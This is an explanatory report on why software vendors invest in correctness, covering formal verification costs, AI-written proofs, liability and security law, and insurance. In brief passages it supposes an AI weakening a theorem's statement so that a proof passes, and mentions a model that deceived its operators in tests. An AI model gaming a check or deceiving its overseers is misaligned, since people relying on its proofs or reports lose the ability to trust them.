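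The C program for seL4 had 8,700 lines. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, and proving it took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, the proof rate was about 2 lines per person per day, or 3.6 counting only the 11 person-years specific to seL4. This was no better than the rate on the Encrypted Packet Interface, although an operating system kernel is much harder to verify. Klein and colleagues expected another kernel like it to take eight person-years in total, about twice the estimate for ordinary development.

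seL4's developers gave up very little running speed. Sending a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on OKL4, a commercial kernel of the same family that used hand-written assembly language for messaging. The fast version of seL4's message code had not yet been verified, but Klein and colleagues said it was similar to code that had been.

They also argued that proof was cheaper than conventional certification, which they put at $10,000 per line for a high Common Criteria level, or $87 million for seL4. The same group's website, Trustworthy Systems, gives the figure as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. If a person-year costs $200,000, the 20 person-years of proof cost $4 million, a saving of about 95 percent on the first figure but only about half on the second.

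### Chips, trains and aircraft

In 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The chip used a table to work out each part of an answer, and five entries were missing. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.3338, but the Pentium gave 1.3337. Intel said an ordinary user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM disagreed and stopped shipping computers with the chip. That December Intel offered a free replacement to anyone who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million.

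Intel's sales kept growing, so buyers did not leave. The expense came from replacing a physical product, as in the earlier carmaker example. Intel greatly expanded its use of formal verification afterwards, starting with arithmetic. It relied on proof instead of much of its usual testing for the part of its 2008 Core i7 processor that does calculations.

Intel engineers also used TLA+, a mathematical language for describing a design before anyone builds it. *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes their results on one new chip design, which had fewer bugs per line than their other designs. In the areas they had checked in advance, only one design bug reached the finished chip. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that one part of the chip would never interact with certain others, so they didn't check that case.

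Paris opened Métro line 14 in October 1998, with driverless trains running as little as 85 seconds apart. A fault in the software that kept them apart could have killed passengers. The contractor, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical part with the B method, in which engineers begin with an abstract specification and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version still meets the previous one. This produced about 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved more than nine-tenths of the statements automatically, and people proved the rest in about seven months of work. Testers found no bugs in this code, and none appeared in its first years of service.

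Matra's seven months for 86,000 lines can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 years, because the seven months leave out the work of writing the specifications and their detailed versions. Matra's engineers also wrote simple code with proof in mind, while a kernel like seL4 has to handle interrupts and manage the computer's memory. Matra's transport business, which Siemens later took over, sold the same approach to other railways. It is one of the clearest examples of a vendor making money from proof.

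Airbus used proof partly to save on testing. For some of the A380's flight software, its engineers proved that small pieces of code met their specifications instead of testing each piece. Airbus also used Astrée, a program that automatically checks code for errors such as dividing by zero or reading outside a table. In 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to show that 132,000 lines of flight control code for the A340 contained no such errors. Aviation authorities already required exhaustive checks, so the alternative to proof was expensive testing, an expense most software companies don't have.

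### What Amazon got from checking its designs

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, began using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, an article its engineers published in 2015, explains that people are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" events happen in very large systems. By 2013, Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests per second. At that rate, a one-in-a-trillion fault occurs about every ten days.

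Amazon mostly checked designs rather than proving programs correct. An engineer describes the design in TLA+, along with the events that could affect it, such as a machine failing or a message arriving late. They also state what must always be true, for example that the system never loses data it has confirmed as saved. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of events in a small version of the system and reports any sequence that breaks the rule.

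The engineer who designed the replication system for DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, had tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and described the design in it, all in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that reviews and tests had missed, which could lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps. It later found two serious bugs in other algorithms. He thought that using TLA+ from the start would have taken less time than his informal proofs did.

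TLA+ uncovered two subtle bugs in a new network algorithm for S3. An engineer also tried it on an algorithm whose known bug had appeared only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and beginners were getting useful results in two to three weeks. AWS (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code.

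Checking also let Amazon make its services faster. The 2015 article mentions changes that engineers "would not have dared" to make without it, such as letting more operations run at the same time. Brooker and Desai's 2025 follow-up, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, gives figures for two improvements. A model of the Aurora database's design showed that a transaction spread over several machines could finish after 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Amazon's engineers also rewrote the RSA encryption code for one of the company's processors and proved the new version correct. It could handle up to 94 percent more work.

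In these cases Amazon did not have to choose between correctness and running speed. Engineers normally leave a margin of safety because they are unsure what will break, and they can use proof to find which parts of that margin they can remove. Amazon owns the machines, so it keeps the savings. Brooker also argued in The BugBash podcast's *Scaling Correctness* that careful work at the start leads to faster delivery. These accounts come from people who championed the method inside Amazon, and they include neither its cost nor a comparison with similar teams that did without it.

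Amazon's engineers could not be sure that their code matched the design they had checked, so in 2023 the company built a tool that compares logs from running systems with the specification. Amazon has reserved full proof for a few critical parts, such as Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and the boundary that separates customers' virtual machines from the host computer.

The models of release timing suggested that a vendor who runs software for its customers might ship with more defects, but that care is worthwhile when a patch cannot undo the damage. A patch cannot restore lost data, and Amazon took great care to avoid losing any.

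### Selling proof to other people

Praxis, a company in Bath, England, sold software with very few defects. It wrote precise specifications, programmed in SPARK, a restricted language designed for proof, and offered a warranty under which it fixed defects for free. One of its systems, delivered around 1999, had about 100,000 lines of code and issued the digital certificates for a smart-card scheme. Customers found four faults in the first year, and Praxis fixed them under the warranty. Its staff produced about 28 lines per person per day, counting all work from requirements to testing. This was much faster than the development of seL4 because Praxis proved only selected properties.

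A warranty like this partly solves the lemons problem, since a careless firm would lose money by offering it. If each repair costs $5,000, four repairs would cost Praxis $20,000, while a rival with one defect per thousand lines would spend $500,000. A customer who cannot judge the code can therefore infer something about its quality from the offer. But promising to repair a fault costs a vendor much less than promising to pay for the damage it does.

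Praxis survived for decades, though under a series of owners, and stayed small. It mostly built one-off systems for customers such as air traffic controllers, defence departments and the smart-card scheme. Each customer paid for the care Praxis took as part of the contract price. Praxis chose a niche and did reasonably well in it.

The seL4 group had more trouble finding paying customers. NICTA, the Australian research institute that employed its members, had set up Open Kernel Labs to sell OKL4, an unverified kernel that went into more than a billion mobile phones, mostly to run the part that handles the radio. General Dynamics bought the company in 2012, and seL4 became free software in 2014. The American military research agency DARPA paid for a project that put seL4 into an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired attackers who were given control of one part of its computer could not reach the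 flight controls.

In 2021 CSIRO, the national science agency that had absorbed NICTA, disbanded the group that developed seL4, saying it wanted to focus on other areas, including AI. Much of the work moved to the University of New South Wales, and the group had to look for new funding. A foundation with company members now supports seL4, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used the kernel in its vehicles.

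OKL4 was in phone makers' products years before seL4 was ready, so they did not necessarily reject seL4 in favour of it. But this history shows how hard it is to earn a return on a proof. Five years after seL4's proof was finished, anyone could use the kernel for free, and a company that benefited from it had little reason to pay for the next proof.

### Why so few software vendors bought proofs

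A failure would have cost Intel, Amazon and the operators of line 14 a lot of money, and they could not have undone it with a patch. Airbus sells its aircraft to airlines, but a crash caused by its software would cost it a great deal too. By contrast, a vendor of packaged software can usually send out a patch for almost nothing, and its licence normally excludes liability for customers' losses.

Packaged software is also harder to specify. Everyone agrees that two trains must not occupy the same piece of track, but it is much less clear what a word processor should do when someone pastes a table into a footnote, and the answer may change with the next version. A hand-written proof of last year's version does little to help sell this year's. Peter Neumann, who worked on provably secure systems at SRI International in the 1970s, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that by the time anyone had evaluated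 a system, the vendor had "moved on to three or four versions later".

A few vendors have used proof where these obstacles were smaller. Windows crashes often came from drivers, which other companies write to control devices such as printers, but customers blamed Microsoft. In the 2000s Microsoft developed a tool that automatically checked whether a driver followed Windows' rules. Firefox has included verified encryption code since 2017. Encryption has an exact mathematical definition that rarely changes, and a browser can use the new code without its users noticing. AbsInt, a German company, sells CompCert to makers of safety-critical equipment, who also have a lot to lose from an error.

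Cost and lack of skill mattered as well. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the need to write proofs by hand. If that is right, much cheaper proofs should bring in many new buyers. The effect will be smaller if vendors avoided verification because someone else paid for their failures.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is well suited to this work because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a source of fallible suggestions for a strict checker. The model may generate a thousand bad proofs, which wastes time and money, but the checker rejects them all.

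Progress was very fast in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used one theorem from seL4 to show why language models struggled with systems software proofs. Two reasoning models identified the kind of proof but could not apply a standard step correctly.

By the autumn, AI agents had verified a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the proof of xv6, a small version of Unix that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed to be verified. Unlike seL4 in 2009, it runs on several processors at once, and the proof covers the compiled program, including the startup code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The work took 102 days, including developing the method. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long,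 nearly all of it written by agents or generated by tools.

| Program | Lines of code | Human effort on the proof | Lines per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface | Over 4,000 | 3 to 9 person-years, at the estimated rate | 2 to 6 |
| seL4, including new tools | 8,700 | 20 person-years | 2 |
| seL4, kernel-specific work only | 8,700 | 11 person-years | 3.6 |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 | At most 204 person-days | At least 33 |

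Assuming the paper's two authors did all the human work on xv6, a person working with AI can apparently verify roughly ten times as much code per day as the seL4 team did. Both authors are leading experts on operating systems, so an ordinary company might do much worse. The comparison also leaves out the cost of running the AI.

The agents found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One kernel bug could leave a termination mark on an unused entry in the list of running programs, so the next program to use that entry would stop as soon as it started. Tests had missed another kernel bug because students ran xv6 only on a simulated computer whose default settings differed from those in the official hardware specification.

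The largest verification project so far covers software that companies already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a statement about every possible input of up to 64 megabytes, then proved that statement. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

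These programs ran on a relatively simple type of processor called RISC-V. Most office computers and servers use the more complicated x86 type. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that frontier models, guided by experts, have also produced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (July 2026) estimated what it would cost to prove seL4 with AI. The kernel's proof contains 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals, and an existing AI system cost an average of $12.60 per problem in its tests, which gives a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The 11 person-years of work specific to seL4 would cost $2.2 million at $200,000 per person-year, so the AI would save $0.4 million to $1.3 million. The estimate assumes that seL4's goals are about as hard as the test problems and that the AI can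 prove them all.

Researchers have since begun competing to make program verification cheaper. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presents a system that decides which goals to work on and how much to spend on each. It cost up to 30.9 percent less than the best alternative while solving the most problems on all five benchmarks.

### What people still have to do

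Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the proofs, but they planned the method in detail and helped design the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The finished theorem states what the system may print when a user types certain commands. It does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything, or that one program cannot spy on another. Someone has to notice such gaps and decide whether they matter.

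An AI could also make a proof easier by weakening the statement to be proved. In a recent example from mathematics, some computer-checked proofs did not cover a paper's main claim, though no deception was involved. OpenAI released hundreds of papers in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what a reader should check before relying on such a proof. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the blog notes that for about 38 of 290 results, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked" could easily have assumed so.

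The proof checker can also contain mistakes, although AI is helping with this problem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes a second checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent, under close human supervision. Proof did not make the software slower here either, since the second checker needs only 69 percent as many processor instructions as the official one to check Lean's main mathematical library.

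In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing specifications and assumptions becomes the main difficulty. They describe an Anthropic manager who asked Claude to describe a piece of the company's software in Lean and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short requests. They agree that the bugs were real, but say this does not establish that the software is now correct. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But the xv6 project supports their argument, since its team spent much of their own effort on specifications.

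### Does cheap proof remove the trade-off?

Almost every vendor wants its program never to crash or read memory it shouldn't, so nobody has to write a new specification for each product. Anthropic could start from existing tests. A vendor could prove these properties without dropping features or slowing the program, and attackers now have AI to help them find the flaws that the proof would rule out.

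AI also weakens Neumann's objection that software changes too quickly. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, the compiled program changed throughout, which broke many proofs. An agent repaired them all within several hours. A vendor that releases monthly could wait that long, though its product may be hundreds of times larger than xv6.

It is much harder to prove that a payroll program calculates everyone's pay correctly. Someone has to turn tax law, union agreements and the customer's habits into exact statements, then revise them when any of these change. For products like this, deciding exactly what the software should do delays release even when the proofs themselves take little work, so a vendor who skips this step can still ship first.

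Cheaper proof does not change who pays when software fails. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, and a proof would save each of them $100 in losses, $20 of which the vendor would otherwise have to cover. The proof is worth $1 million in total but only $200,000 to the vendor. If it costs $4 million, nobody should buy it. If it costs $100,000, the vendor will buy it. If it costs $500,000, it would save more than it costs, but the vendor will leave it out unless customers can recognise the proof and will pay more for it, or the law makes the vendor cover more of their losses.

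## Which laws and buying rules made correctness pay?

Laws and buying rules can make careless software expensive for vendors even when customers would tolerate it. The strongest evidence comes from aviation and railways, where vendors cannot sell safety-critical software without approval. Laws that require organisations to disclose data breaches seem to have reduced identity theft by a few percent. Europe's new rules on liability and product security are too recent to have measured results, and the US government dropped its main purchasing rule before anyone had measured its effect.

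### Approval before sale

Makers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly. An airline cannot choose a cheaper autopilot whose maker skipped this work, because the regulator would not approve the aircraft. A careful vendor therefore competes only with firms that have borne similar costs.

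The amount of work depends on what could happen if the software failed.

| Level | Worst likely result of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A crash with many deaths | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries, and much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the program |
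| D | Slight inconvenience | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, if the plane is on the ground and either the left or the right wheels are turning. At Level C, one test in which the reversers open might be enough, because it runs the instruction to open them. Level B also requires a test in which they stay shut. Level A requires at least four tests, to show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same.

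This care raises prices. In 2016 Garmin sold the G5, a small cockpit display, for $1,199 for use in home-built planes, which do not need approved instruments. The approved version for factory-built planes cost $2,149, but it came with some extra parts, so approval explains only some of the difference.

When DO-178C came out in 2011, aircraft makers had followed its predecessors for almost 30 years, and investigators had not blamed any fatal airliner crash on code that failed to meet its requirements. But every airliner maker worked under similar rules, so there is no comparison group to show how much the rules helped. Pilots, backup systems and the makers' own fear of crashes may explain much of this good record.

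DO-178C also does much less to establish that the requirements themselves are safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. The software was correct by the definition used here because it did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had badly underestimated the danger.

The crashes also show how approval requirements can keep old designs in use. The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing kept updating it partly because an entirely new aircraft would have needed far more approval work and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a refund of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. It added the fatal software to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

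Railways have a similar system. For the most critical signalling functions, European standards allow at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. No vendor can demonstrate this by testing, because a hundred test systems running for a year would cover less than 1 percent of those hours. Assessors therefore look at how the vendor built the software, and the standards strongly recommend mathematical methods for the highest safety levels. This gives a vendor such as Matra, which already knew how to use proof, an advantage over newcomers that don't.

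Assessors who cannot measure safety directly may reward good paperwork instead. High entry costs also leave buyers with few suppliers. In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, partly because it would have reduced competition in signalling. Approval rules were not the only reason there were so few suppliers, but a firm that has spent years getting a system approved has less to fear from a new rival, careful or not.

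### What licences let vendors avoid

Most software needs no approval, and its vendors use their licences to limit what they owe customers. In 1993 the building contractor M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had corrected it for some customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, describes a wider pattern of courts interpreting licences against users.

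Liability caps can limit what even large customers recover. Delta Air Lines said that the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that their contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the "single-digit millions". In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could allow damages above the cap, but few customers can afford such a lawsuit.

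Schneier (2007), in *Paying the Cost of Insecure Software*, argued that several parties contribute to an attack, including the vendor, the attacker and the network's owner, but the owner pays the whole cost. He wanted vendors to pay part of it so that their chief executives would care about fixing the problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004), which campaigns for business-friendly law, doubted that lawsuits reliably improve products and said developers were already responsible for flaws to some extent.

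### Who should bear the losses?

Making vendors pay for every loss could leave computers less secure, because security also depends on what customers do. Suppose installing a patch costs a company $50 in staff time. Without the patch, it has a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000, so its expected loss is $100 and it installs the patch. If the law makes the vendor pay 60 percent of any loss, the company's expected loss drops to $40. It now saves money by not installing the patch, and attackers can use its machine to reach other people's.

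In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) used a model to compare three policies: making the vendor pay for losses, making the vendor pay customers' costs of installing patches, and having the government set a minimum security standard. The best policy depended on how much patches cost to install and how often attackers used a flaw before the vendor had a patch for it (a zero-day attack).

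In the short run, when the software is already written, making the vendor pay for losses did not benefit society. In the long run, when the vendor could invest in better security, this liability helped only if zero-day attacks were likely enough. Customers cannot protect themselves from these attacks by patching, so the vendor can do the most about them.

August and Tunca found that when zero-day attacks were rare, a minimum standard could work better than making the vendor pay for either losses or patching. When these attacks were more common, making the vendor pay part of the losses was usually best. Making the vendor pay for patching was better if patches were cheap to install and zero-day attacks were still fairly unlikely. Under this model, the case for liability for losses is stronger if AI helps attackers find flaws before vendors do.

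This is a prediction from a model. Software vendors have faced so little liability that researchers have had few chances to test it.

### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may soon change that by treating software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was negligent. A contract cannot remove the right to make such a claim, so a licence term like Timberline's would not protect the vendor.

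Under the directive, a vendor can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety after release, if it still controls the product. The court presumes that a product was defective if the vendor refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

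But only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for work, or the loss of personal data. Someone whose backup program destroys the family photographs may have a claim, but companies such as Mortenson and Delta would not. The directive would therefore put little new pressure on the vendors of most of the business software in this history.

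Even for consumer software, a right to compensation matters only if people use it. In the earlier example, a vendor with a million customers shipped early because it had to cover only $20 of the $100 of harm to each customer. If the law makes it pay everyone in full, it waits. If only one customer in five claims, it again pays an average of $20 per customer and ships early. Waiting would cost $60 million, while shipping early would require $3 million of patches plus compensation, so waiting becomes as cheap as shipping early once 57 percent of customers claim.

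The law firm Covington (2025) expects claims to increase because the directive covers more products and more kinds of harm and is more favorable to claimants. The size of the increase will depend partly on whether lawyers can combine many small losses into one case.

The directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. It also lets a large manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small firm whose program it uses in its products, though injured people can still sue the small firm directly.

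### Europe's security rules for products

In 2024 the European Union also adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most software and connected devices sold there. From 11 December 2027, a vendor may not release a product with known flaws that attackers could exploit. It must ship the product with secure settings, test its security regularly, and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where possible, it must offer these updates separately from new features.

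A longer support period gives a vendor more reason to test before shipping. Suppose six more months of testing would cost $3 million and cut the vendor's spending on security patches from $1 million a year to $300,000. Over two years of support, testing would save $1.4 million, which is less than the testing cost, but over five years it would save $3.5 million. This will matter most to makers of cheap connected devices, many of whom used to stop sending updates soon after a sale. It will matter less to Microsoft, which already supported most versions of Windows for about ten years.

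Breaking the main rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to €250 million, a serious sum even if its customers cannot easily leave.

As Stanislavova explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most vendors will be able to assess their own products, while higher-risk products such as firewalls will need an independent check. Self-assessment does little to help buyers tell careful vendors from careless ones, since both will put the same CE mark on their products. It could still deter carelessness if authorities inspect enough products and impose large enough fines. If carelessness saves a vendor €2 million and the fine is €15 million, care is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is above about 13 percent.

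The Act is about security, so a payroll program that miscalculates wages but is safe from attackers could comply. It applies mainly to software that customers install and devices they buy, and leaves most purely online services to other laws.

One part, already in force since 11 September 2026, requires vendors to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, and fuller details within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users. Vendors send the reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* explains how to use the site but does not give the number of reports. Three months is also too short to tell whether products have improved.

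The Cyber Resilience Act's main dates have not changed. The European Commission confirmed them in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, which also introduced 67 practical examples, aimed especially at small firms.

Many of those firms are not ready. EU Retail Platform's *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) summarises a survey of 194 organisations early that year, in which most small and medium-sized firms had heard of the Act but few had made practical preparations. Open-source developers know even less about it. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 respondents, found no improvement in awareness since the year before. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, 66 percent of those respondents were at most slightly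 familiar with the Act.

The Commission estimates that compliance could directly cost up to €29 billion, according to the trade publication IoT Insider. That is about 2 percent of the market's annual revenue of about €1.485 trillion. Small firms will probably pay a larger share of their revenue, because a risk assessment or a technical file costs much the same however many copies they sell. Authorities must consider a firm's size when they set a fine, and they cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

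The Act is more lenient with open-source projects than with companies. The organisations that look after such projects have some duties but cannot be fined. A company that builds free code into its product must check that the code is safe, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it has written. The Act does not require anyone to fund open-source projects such as OpenBSD, whose volunteers once struggled to pay an electricity bill while large companies relied on their OpenSSH software.

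CircleID's *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck*, an opinion article, argues that the Act's obligations are too broad, which will make it less effective and harder to enforce. The transition rules could also encourage vendors to leave old designs unchanged, because the product requirements apply to products already on the market only if the vendor substantially modifies them after the deadline.

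### A promise to government buyers

The US government tried to use its buying power instead. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from vendors who followed secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that the White House budget office issued detailed instructions in September 2022 and approved a standard form in March 2024. The form required a senior person at the vendor to state that the company protected the computers it built its software on, tracked the code it took from others and checked for flaws.

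A vendor that could not sign the form risked losing federal sales, but a careless vendor could sign it and hope nobody checked. The main deterrent was a law that lets the government recover money from suppliers who make false claims, and it applied with or without the form. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold systems with security flaws to agencies while claiming that the systems met security standards. Illumina did not admit wrongdoing, and the payment was about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

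The policy soon lost political support. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations. The administration then ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the government's complaint that "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

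Steve Lipner, who had cancelled DEC's secure VAX system in 1990, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written on behalf of the industry group SAFECode, he said that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidelines. If he is right, the form added little work for careful vendors, but it also gave them no way to show that they did more than the minimum.

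Agencies may still ask for the form, but they can now set their own requirements. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects this to create more uncertainty for sellers. A vendor might have to give one agency the old form and another a list of its product's components. An agency that knows its own risks could also demand more than the form requires, giving careful vendors an advantage.

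The government was right to call the process "unproven", but the form had been in use for less than two years. Nobody seems to have compared flaws in products whose makers signed it with flaws in similar products whose makers did not.

### Making failures public

Researchers have better evidence about laws that require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their data. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other American state later passed one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare identity theft in states that already had a law and states that did not.

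In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent from 2002 to 2009. The true effect may be larger, since a company with customers in California had to obey California's law even if its own state had none. Some of the reduction may have come from people cancelling their cards after a warning, rather than from better security. Bisogni and Asghari also found a slight reduction from 2005 to 2017.

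These laws put pressure on the organisation that lost the data, which is usually the software vendor's customer. A hospital that has to write to 100,000 patients about a breach may buy safer software next time, but only if it can tell which software is safer. The breach may also have been the hospital's own fault, for example if an employee gave away a password.

Publicity about the flaws themselves has a more direct effect on vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that, on any given day, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. But publicity also alerts attackers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, vendors must report exploited flaws to authorities and users straight away, but need not publish full details until a repair is available. Withholding details is safer for customers, though it may put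 less pressure on a slow vendor.

### Do insurers charge more for risky software?

Unlike most buyers, insurers see thousands of claims and can work out which products lead to losses. If insurers charged more to companies that used a risky product, its vendor would have to improve it, cut its price or lose sales.

A few insurers have tried charging more for the use of riskier software. In 2001, the year before Microsoft stopped work on Windows to improve its security, the American insurance agency J.S. Wurzler began charging clients 5 to 15 percent more if they used Windows NT for their internet operations. But its reason had as much to do with people as with software. Wurzler had found that administrators of Windows systems tended to have less training and to change jobs more often. Larger insurers did not adopt the surcharge.

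Almost two decades later, premiums still depended mostly on other things. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied more than 200 cyber insurance policies filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on a company's size and industry. The more sophisticated ones also adjusted the price for the company's security practices, which they learned about from questionnaires.

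Insurers now have better data on particular products. Coalition, which scans its customers' networks from outside, reported that businesses with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without one. Some of those businesses may have been careless in other ways, so the firewall may not account for the whole difference.

Even an accurate surcharge might be too small to change what companies buy. If a firewall adds 10 percent to a company's $20,000 annual insurance premium, replacing it with a safer one would save $2,000 a year. If switching costs $15,000, the company would need seven and a half years to recover the money. The company would have a much stronger reason to switch if its insurer refused coverage until the firewall was replaced.

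Much of the harm from bad software is uninsured. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion that large American companies lost in the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers had little reason to press CrowdStrike over the remaining $4.3 billion or more.

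## Have safety-focused AI developers lost ground so far?

Anthropic, the AI developer best known for stressing safety, gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot when it held back its model Claude in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, but by 2026 Anthropic was taking in more money. The delay did not ruin the company, but it is much less clear whether customers rewarded its caution or how cautious it still is.

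### Three things people call safety

Customers care much more about reliability than about other kinds of AI safety. If a model invents a court case or deletes the wrong files, the customer doesn't get what they paid for and usually finds out.

Developers also block some harmful uses, for example by training a model not to help build weapons. Most customers never run into these limits, but for those who do, the product lacks a feature they wanted.

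Finally, a developer can take care over risks to everyone else, for example by delaying a model that deceived its operators in tests, or one whose early release would push rivals to hurry. Most of the benefit of such a delay is an externality, because it goes to people who are not the developer's customers. If a month of extra testing prevented $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people, each customer's share of the benefit would be about 12 cents.

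Insurers are unlikely to make developers pay for catastrophic risks. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Employees soon asked their managers whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Their concern was mainly about reliability, as they worried that LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were wrong, and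 Google's main business was answering questions.

Anthropic gave a different reason. It had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing the model internally instead of releasing it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. His concern was the risk to everyone else, but the delay did not achieve its main aim, because the release of ChatGPT started the race about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had made the right decision, but it was "not totally clear-cut".

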